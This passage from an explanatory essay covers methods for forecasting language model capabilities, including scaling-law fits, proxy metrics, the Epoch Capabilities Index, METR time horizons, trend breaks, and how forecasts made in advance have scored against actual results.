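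The formula also requires every small model to solve every problem at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates take too many attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the other predictions as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

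The forecast is impressive because it covered a factor of 1,000 in compute and OpenAI recorded it in advance. But the 15 problems it left out are the kind on which small models fail and a large one might suddenly succeed. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

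A later test suggests that a factor of 1,000 in compute is unusually far to extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes repeated attempts to predict a model's pass rate from models trained with less compute. For the benchmark and models tested, the forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI may have been able to extrapolate further because it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales.

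### Fitting accuracy to compute

A simpler method is to plot ordinary scores against training compute and extend the curve. Owen did this in 2024 for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Scores on both benchmarks are averages over many subjects or tasks. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025), Owen proposed that performance follows an S-shaped curve and can be predicted, with smaller errors when the fit includes more models.

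Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested whether the method also works for individual benchmarks. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, all in the same way, and fitted a separate curve to each of 12 popular benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

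For example, suppose a model scores 55% on a test with four options. Guessing would earn 25%, so its rescaled accuracy is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.4, and −ln 0.4 is 0.92. If α is 0.2, a model with 6.7 times the compute has a value of 0.92/6.7^0.2, or about 0.63. The rescaled accuracy is then e^(−0.63) = 0.53, which corresponds to a score of 65%. (The starting score and α are invented.)

The researchers fitted the curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible curve with several extra constants fitted the small models more closely, but its predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 2.5 points.

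Other forecasters use two steps. They predict the loss on the correct answers from compute, then convert that loss into a score. This makes sense if the smooth quantity is easier to extrapolate, but errors in the predicted loss carry over into the score. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, the two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, while the direct method missed by 1.5. (This average comes from a separate comparison, so it differs from the 2.0 above.)

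Krajewski and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict with Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that only 18 of 46 tasks had a smooth, predictable trend. They kept the training data and method fixed, chose well-known benchmarks, and fitted the curves only to models that scored at least five points better than guessing. They also report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute that varies by task. Their method therefore works only on tasks that models have already begun to learn.

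There may also be no single formula that suits every task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Its training data came from 9,504 curves of accuracy over time, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 language model training runs. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

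The average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to each task. The S-shaped curves had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. On runs from unfamiliar model families, the curves' errors were about four times as large as on runs that differed only in their random seed.

The network also gives a range for each prediction. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Some tasks were still hard to predict. On BoolQ, its average error was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from always predicting the task's average score in the training data. The network also needs the first fifth of a run as input, so it can forecast to at most five times the compute already used.

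### Predicting some scores from others

Most developers train only a few sizes of each model, which is too few points for a reliable curve. Combining models from different developers would give more points, but equal compute doesn't buy equal ability if one developer has better data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's solution was to use the three weighted sums from their analysis, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Calling these S1, S2 and S3, they predicted the score on a new task as

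score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b1 × S1 + b2 × S2 + b3 × S3 + a

The constants a, b1, b2 and b3 differ from task to task. Within one family of models, S1 rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line is different for each family.

On such a curve, a steady rise in x can look like a jump in the score. If each tenfold increase in compute raises x by 3, the score can go from 5% to 50% to 95% as x goes from −3 to 0 to 3. Errors in x change the predicted score most in the middle of the curve. An error of 1 can change a prediction from 50% to 73%, but near the bottom it would change one only from 5% to 12%.

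Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: two arithmetic tasks, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they set the cutoff at a quarter of that compute because many of the weaker models were already very good at them. The three sums predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. In several cases, the forecast located the steep part of the curve using only models that scored slightly better than guessing.

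They also published their formulas in May 2024, then tested them on 20 models collected by that September. The formulas still worked, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which is much larger than most models in the original data. This is better evidence than a test on existing models, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

Their claim to have predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, rests on less evidence. They held back the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks for testing, which was two models on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but three are too few to show how often the method would fail.

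More importantly for a forecaster, the inputs are the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks, which nobody has before the model exists. To forecast from compute alone, a developer first has to predict S1, S2 and S3 for a larger model in the same family, and any error in those predictions affects the forecast for every task. The method is most useful after training, when standard tests are easy to run and the test of interest is hard to run.

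### Early signs in models that still fail

Some researchers look for other signs of progress on tasks where models still score at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes training small models further on the task itself, which lets models start to succeed at a smaller scale than they otherwise would. The researchers measured this shift and used it to estimate the scale at which larger models would succeed without the extra training.

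The researchers could predict the point of emergence using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. This is useful because curve fitting can't handle the problem, but the range is short, since doubling both a model's size and its training text already quadruples compute. The researchers don't know whether the extra training speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability it already had. They warn that the method may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, as agents' tasks do.

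Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for partial progress without extra training. They give the model an expert's solution and check how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. For example, the expert's token might be among a small model's five most likely tokens 60% of the time and a larger model's 75% of the time, even though both get every final answer wrong.

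The researchers calculate ten such measures and average each over the solution in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens. From the resulting 80 possible proxies for the real score, they choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of a training run.

The main forecasting test used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. Each method was fitted to the first 80,000 training steps and then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

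| Benchmark | From proxy | From loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average error | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

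The proxies had less than half the average error of the other two methods, and came closest on five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues say the proxies were comparable even where another method came closer, but this isn't true of OpenBookQA or ARC Easy. All ten results come from one training run of one model, and the benchmarks are fairly easy multiple-choice tests. The researchers have not yet shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, where it would be most valuable.

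These figures give the size of each error but not its direction, so they don't show how much the errors would cancel in an average. The typical error in the average score would be about 2 points if the ten forecasts from compute missed in independent directions, and about 5.5 points if they all missed in the same direction.

### Tuning the small models

All the methods that start from small models assume that those models are about as good as they could be for their size, but Lourie and colleagues found that they often aren't. Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and small models are much more sensitive to bad choices than larger ones. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within a small margin of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

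To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law in the losses. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate. It became clear with 64, but they needed 256 for an accurate forecast.

Poor tuning can therefore make predictable progress look unpredictable, and it can also bias a forecast. If a researcher tunes the smallest models worst, those models' losses are too high, the fitted curve is too steep, and the forecast for a large model is too optimistic. Tuning small models well takes relatively little compute. If the training text grows in proportion to model size, one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model.

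Extrapolation has limits even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues independently estimated the same scaling law several times, using 128 runs each time. The curves agreed near the data. Further out, they increasingly depended on E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and the estimates of E varied widely. They recommend comparing two model designs at scales close to those they tested, and treating the far end of the curves with suspicion.

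### Equal loss and equal capability

A 2025 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, as long as the training data stays the same. If this held whatever the training data, a good forecast of loss might seem enough to predict abilities. Lourie and colleagues report that the finding holds even for models with different hyperparameters or different ways of dividing text into tokens. They plotted accuracy on a few tasks against loss for two designs that differ in where they place one type of layer, and both followed the same trend.

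This result means that one curve connects loss to the score on each task, but it doesn't establish the curve's shape at losses that no model has reached. Suppose two designs both score 40% on a task at a loss of 2.0. The result implies that their scores will also match at a loss of 1.8, but that shared score could be 45% or 80%. To find out, somebody has to train a model to that loss and test it.

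The result is still very useful for choosing between designs, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute will also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute, whatever they turn out to be. But the link between loss and abilities is an empirical regularity, and near a threshold the random seed may determine whether a model has a narrow skill.

The condition about training data is also essential. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same sources of web text, code, mathematics and other material, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tasks such as HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers also found that models from different developers could have equal loss on a sample of text but different scores on MMLU. Patel and colleagues studied 18 reasoning models with different training data and post-training,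 and also found that loss on ordinary web text poorly predicted how the models ranked on hard tasks. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' best combination of proxies.

Ge and colleagues address this by giving some tokens more weight than others when calculating the loss. How well a model predicts the next number in a calculation, for example, may reveal more about its mathematical ability than how well it predicts "the". Their program learns the weights from the test scores of existing models, so it needs a task on which some models have already made progress.

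A change in training data affects forecasts for some tasks more than others. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment using web text from C4 instead of their mixture of web text, code and mathematics. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models still did clearly better than guessing, and their scores fitted the same kind of curve with new constants. On coding and mathematics, the models stayed at chance, so a forecaster using the old curves would have wrongly predicted steady progress.

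### Adding post-training

Most of these curves describe models before post-training, which changes scores on some tests much more than on others. OpenAI found that, averaged over the exams it tested, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. On tests where post-training makes a large difference, two developers who start from the same model can end up with very different scores.

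Zhang and colleagues therefore predict the best score that developers are likely to get from a given amount of pretraining compute. They call this the capability boundary and define it as the score that 98% of post-trained models at that level of compute don't exceed. They used thousands of publicly available models to fit an S-shaped curve of this boundary against the logarithm of compute for each of six benchmarks. At 10^24 operations, for example, the boundary was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics benchmark.

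To see whether the boundaries last, the researchers divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point error can still mean that twice as many models as expected exceeded the boundary (4% instead of 2%). A single boundary that ignored compute also did fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curves.

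The test also covered only compute levels found in both periods, so it shows that a boundary can stay valid as methods change, but not that it would hold for much larger models.

Mathematics was the main exception. New models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected, mostly at the high end of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases may come from training on more text, which raises compute even when the number of parameters is fixed. But models that had only been through next-token training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics, which suggests that post-training affects mathematics scores much more than scores on tests of knowledge.

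A forecaster can allow for a post-training method that already exists. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models that answered GSM8K questions directly and another to models that wrote out their reasoning first. Using only the weaker models, they predicted fairly accurately how much the stronger ones would gain from writing out their reasoning. But this worked only because somebody had already discovered the technique and tried it on weaker models. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a new kind of training method could raise the boundary at every level of compute, and that their approach would reveal this only after new models had exceeded the old boundary.

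## When a trend over time holds and when it breaks

Most people who need a forecast want to know what models will be able to do by a certain date, not with a certain amount of compute. A government, for example, may need to decide when a new safety rule should take effect. Extending a trend by date means assuming that developers will keep raising their spending and finding better methods at the same rate as before.

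### From compute to dates

Suppose that developers use five times as much training compute each year, and that better methods make each operation three times as useful. The effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, it rises by

10 × log10(15) = 11.8 points a year

If the growth in spending slows so that compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows 6-fold and the score rises by 7.8 points a year. A forecast by date that assumed the faster growth would therefore be too high. (All these numbers are invented.)

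Neither growth rate is fixed. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which helps to pay for compute, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied whether current trends could continue to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks in compute, power and data. But the inputs would have to keep growing exponentially just to sustain the same pace.

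New methods are harder to project because nobody can plot a discovery in advance. A trend over time can still hold if many small improvements arrive at a fairly steady rate. It is more likely to break when one new method brings as much improvement as many ordinary ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To see a trend over several years, forecasters need a measure that works for both old and new models. As Epoch AI notes, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer tell better models apart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, more than 50 of them by November 2026 according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. A program estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness s for each benchmark, so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the real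 scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a steepness of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 160 and 170 would both score almost 100% on the old benchmark, but 88% and 98% on the new one. A model with a capability of 140 would score 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. The program can put both benchmarks on one scale by using models like this, whose scores are not close to 0% or 100% on either.

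Epoch AI's index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. It also argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models that exist when people write them. A straight line on this scale is useful for forecasting the index, but it doesn't show that ability grows by equal amounts each year.

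Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores change. ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5's score as 161 when it took first place in June 2026, and by September the score was 162.5. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in one edition, 126.2 in a later one, and 122 in Globaia's chart from November 2026. Most revisions are small compared with the changes discussed below, but four points is a lot when the trend rises by 8 to 15 points a year.

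### Two extrapolations of the index

Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast the best ECI score at each date rose between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to these scores, then fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best two-line fit had its breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

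Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each extra constant. Lower is better. One line scored 48.8 and two scored 43.6, which favours two lines by a factor of

e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2) = 13.5

This is fairly strong evidence of a break, but it comes from only 17 models. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new pace could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

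To see what the break would have done to a forecast, suppose that someone in April 2024 had known the older slope. The best model was then GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6. By September 2026, 2.4 years later, the forecast would be

127.6 + 2.4 × 8.3 = 147.5

The actual best score was 167, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The forecast would have been almost 20 points too low, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The old trend line would not have reached 167 until the end of 2028.

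The newer slope did much better. The best score in Epoch AI's data to December 2025 was 154.0, for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November. Extending the newer slope from there to September 2026 gives

154.0 + 0.79 × 15.5 = 166.2

This forecast covers nine and a half months and the other covers 29, but the shorter period isn't the main reason for its accuracy. The older slope would have given 134 nine and a half months after April 2024, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142.7 by then.

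Both calculations rely partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI had not yet created the index in April 2024 and estimated the older slope knowing what came later. An Epoch AI analysis using data from 1 September 2026 provides a better test. The last model in its trend line was Claude Fable 5, from June. Extended to 3 September, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the line gave 165.3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, well within that range.

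The next big release, Claude Fable 5.2, fits Epoch AI's line less well. Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Globaia gives its ECI score as 174. Epoch AI's line gives 167.9 for that date, with a 90% range that goes up to 173.9. But Globaia's chart uses the later edition of the index, in which GPT-4 scores only 122, so part of the gap may come from the recalculation.

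### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more natural unit, the time skilled people take to do a task. The tasks it collects are mostly in software and machine learning. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks to cover both weak and strong models. One set has 66 tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

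METR then fits a curve that relates a model's success to the time that people need. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute ones. The horizon describes the length of the task for a person, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

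METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 207 days. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. Continuing the old trend would have given

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

for the later model. METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times as long. On the old trend, models would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

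METR had warned in its original report that progress might be speeding up, but a forecaster couldn't tell from that which pace to use instead. METR's older results, included on Epoch AI's page on the ECI break, give time horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A forecaster who measured growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have calculated a doubling time of 211 days, while one who started from Claude 3 Opus would have got 115. Starting from Claude 3 Opus rather favours a fast trend, because another model already had a longer horizon. The table compares all these extrapolations with the results.

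| Measure | Starting value | Assumed pace | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 | 127.6 in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 147.5 | 167 |
| ECI, September 2026 | 154.0 in November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 166.2 | 167 |
| Time horizon, February 2026 | 60 minutes in February 2025 | Doubling every 207 days | 3.2 hours | About 12 hours |
| Time horizon, February 2026 | 60 minutes in February 2025 | Doubling every 115 days | 8.0 hours | About 12 hours |

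The 60-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026 after adding long tasks and removing some flawed ones. The figure was nearly the same in the older edition, at 56 minutes, but recent progress as a whole looks faster in the new one.

Individual measurements are also very uncertain. In the older edition, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 20.4 hours. The 207-day trend gives 2.5 hours for that date, which is inside the interval, so a forecaster could not have been sure from that model alone that the pace had changed.

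The problem gets worse as models improve. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. Suppose that the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours and a model completes 80% of them. If k is 1, the formula gives a horizon of 32 hours, but if k is 2, it gives 16. The test can't show which is right, because the answer depends on how the model would do on longer tasks, which the test doesn't include. Globaia reports that the longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So the time horizon can no longer show whether the fast trend of 2025 has continued.

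### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

Epoch AI notes that the faster pace roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers post-train these language models by reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

This is later than April, but the April date comes from a method that requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to the best reasoning models and the best other models. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or almost nine months of progress at the slower pace. Extended backwards, the two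 lines cross in February 2024, before any reasoning models were on the market, so forcing them to meet makes the break look earlier than the jump that caused it.

In a wider comparison, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) gave strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth did not. Across those three, a pair of separate lines also predicted the new results best.

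The size of the break also depends on how slow the earlier period looks. GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out, and it kept the top ECI score for about a year. It scored 126.2, roughly three points above the line Epoch AI later fitted to it and its successors. Starting a trend with a model that was unusually strong for its time makes progress look slow for a while. This probably helps explain why Epoch AI found a slope of 6 points a year when it started with GPT-4 and 8.3 when it included models from 2021 and 2022.

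People outside the AI companies probably couldn't have predicted the break by extending a curve, because there were no earlier reasoning models to fit one to. OpenAI's researchers presumably expected gains on mathematics and coding, since they trained the models on such problems, but that is different from publishing a forecast that average progress would nearly double. The consequences were unclear even after the release. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, recall that reasoning models still had "uncertain implications" when the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025.

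A forecast based on training compute would not have helped much either. Bengio and colleagues write that the gains on difficult tests during 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Forecasters who fitted curves to models without this kind of post-training could have accurately predicted the performance of the next model of the same type and still underestimated the best model on the market.

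This is better evidence against trend extrapolation than any story about translation, because the average itself changed in a way that surprised forecasters. Errors on single tasks don't cancel out when one new method raises scores on many tasks together. But the average then followed another fairly straight line for about two years. Although long forecasts from the old line were badly wrong, a forecaster who refitted the trend after a few reasoning models had come out could have made good forecasts of the index again.

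### A possible second break

METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including test results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

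The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Globaia puts the rate at about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after it. If both rates are right, a forecast for Anthropic's models based on the earlier trend would already be about a year behind.

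The ratio depends a good deal on which models are included, and it drops to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with only Anthropic's public models, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. The ratio also varies with the choice of breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which contains notes on Anthropic's earlier report about Claude Mythos Preview, records ratios between 1.86 and 4.28.

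Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors, which can make one company improve faster than the field. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best score rose from 150.0 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or 23 points a year. The best score from any company rose from 153.1 to 162.5 over almost the same period, or 17 points a year. That is only slightly above Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, so the public data to June give little reason to think the whole field had doubled its pace.

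METR acknowledges two other reasons why the speed-up may look too large. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which models may improve more than on other work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too small if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities properly, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. As thezvi notes, METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so if the break is real, it is another one that well-informed people did not predict.

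A forecaster can't tell at first whether a few high scores are a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the difference matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Epoch AI's trend gives a score of 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. That range accounts for uncertainty in the fitted line and for models scoring above or below it, but not for a change in slope. If the slope had doubled in early September 2026, the January score would be about five points above the trend, still within the range. After two years at the doubled slope, it would be 28 points above.

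### The average and its parts in 2026

Scores on some tasks changed much more abruptly than the index in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The best score was about 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March. In September the best score was 62.7%, achieved by Astra under the foundation's standard conditions. The best ECI score rose by only about eight points in the same six months, close to its trend.

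With the steepness of 0.2 in the earlier example, a rise of eight ECI points would have taken a score from 0.5% to about 2.4%. A forecaster could have been almost exactly right about the ECI and wrong by 60 percentage points about ARC-AGI-3. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know how steep this benchmark's curve was, and scores near zero give very little information about that.

Cyber security showed a similar, less extreme difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and in 2026 scores on its cyber tasks rose faster than their earlier trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's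 network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Yet GPT-5.5's ECI score was 158.7, slightly below the 160.1 that Epoch AI's trend line gives for its release date, so someone using the index to judge the danger of cyber attacks would have seen nothing unusual.

Forecasters have also tried to use general trends to predict scores on particular benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues extended the trend over time in models' general ratings, which come from people comparing pairs of answers, then converted the predicted ratings into scores on tests of agents. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and agents with a simpler setup 54%.

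Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for recent methods that let models use more compute while answering. But in the Epoch AI data that Globaia charts, the best score had reached only 83% by November 2026. On that evidence, the forecast for the best agents was at least four points too high, during a period when METR's time horizon grew much faster than its old trend.

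## How forecasts made in advance have scored

Someone who extends an old trend line today already knows the result, and can choose a starting point or benchmark that makes the extrapolation look accurate. Forecasts recorded in advance avoid this problem. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened.

### Percentiles and calibration

These groups usually ask for a range of possible results with probabilities attached. Suppose a forecaster gives the best score on a test next June a 10% chance of being below 55%, a 50% chance of being below 70% and a 90% chance of being below 85%. Those three scores are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of her forecast. The 50th percentile is her median, and the range from the 10th to the 90th is her 80% interval. If she gave a 40% chance to a score of 67% or lower, and the actual score is 67%, the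 result falls at her 40th percentile.

A forecaster is calibrated if things happen as often as she says they will. Over many questions, about 10% of results should fall below her 10th percentile, and about 80% should fall inside her 80% intervals. Checking this takes many questions. With only ten, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer results will fall inside even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals.

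Forecasts can fail in three ways. If most results land at high percentiles of a forecaster's predicted ranges, she is biased towards slow progress, and anyone who knows this can shift her forecasts upwards. If too many results land at both extremes, her ranges are too narrow and need widening. She can also be unbiased and calibrated but no more accurate than a simple rule, such as "the recent trend will continue".

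### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform whose users win money for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, were for language. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The other two tested how well models recognized videos and images altered to cause errors.

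| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Both language results, on MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MATH was about 7% when they answered, and they thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress and was surprised that they predicted 52% by 2025, but models reached 50% in 2022. Hypermind limited how wide a forecast its users could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH.

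The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and the paper appeared one day before the deadline. If it had appeared two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round, for which he had registered his own forecasts in July 2022. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The combined forecast from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters made their forecasts a month after him, when his were already public, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

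Two results are too few to show that a forecaster is calibrated, as Steinhardt acknowledged. If a forecaster is calibrated, two results will both fall inside her 80% intervals 64% of the time. If her "80%" intervals really contain only half of all results, this will still happen 25% of the time. Both of Steinhardt's results were also within 16 percentiles of the median, which happens only about one time in ten even with perfect calibration.

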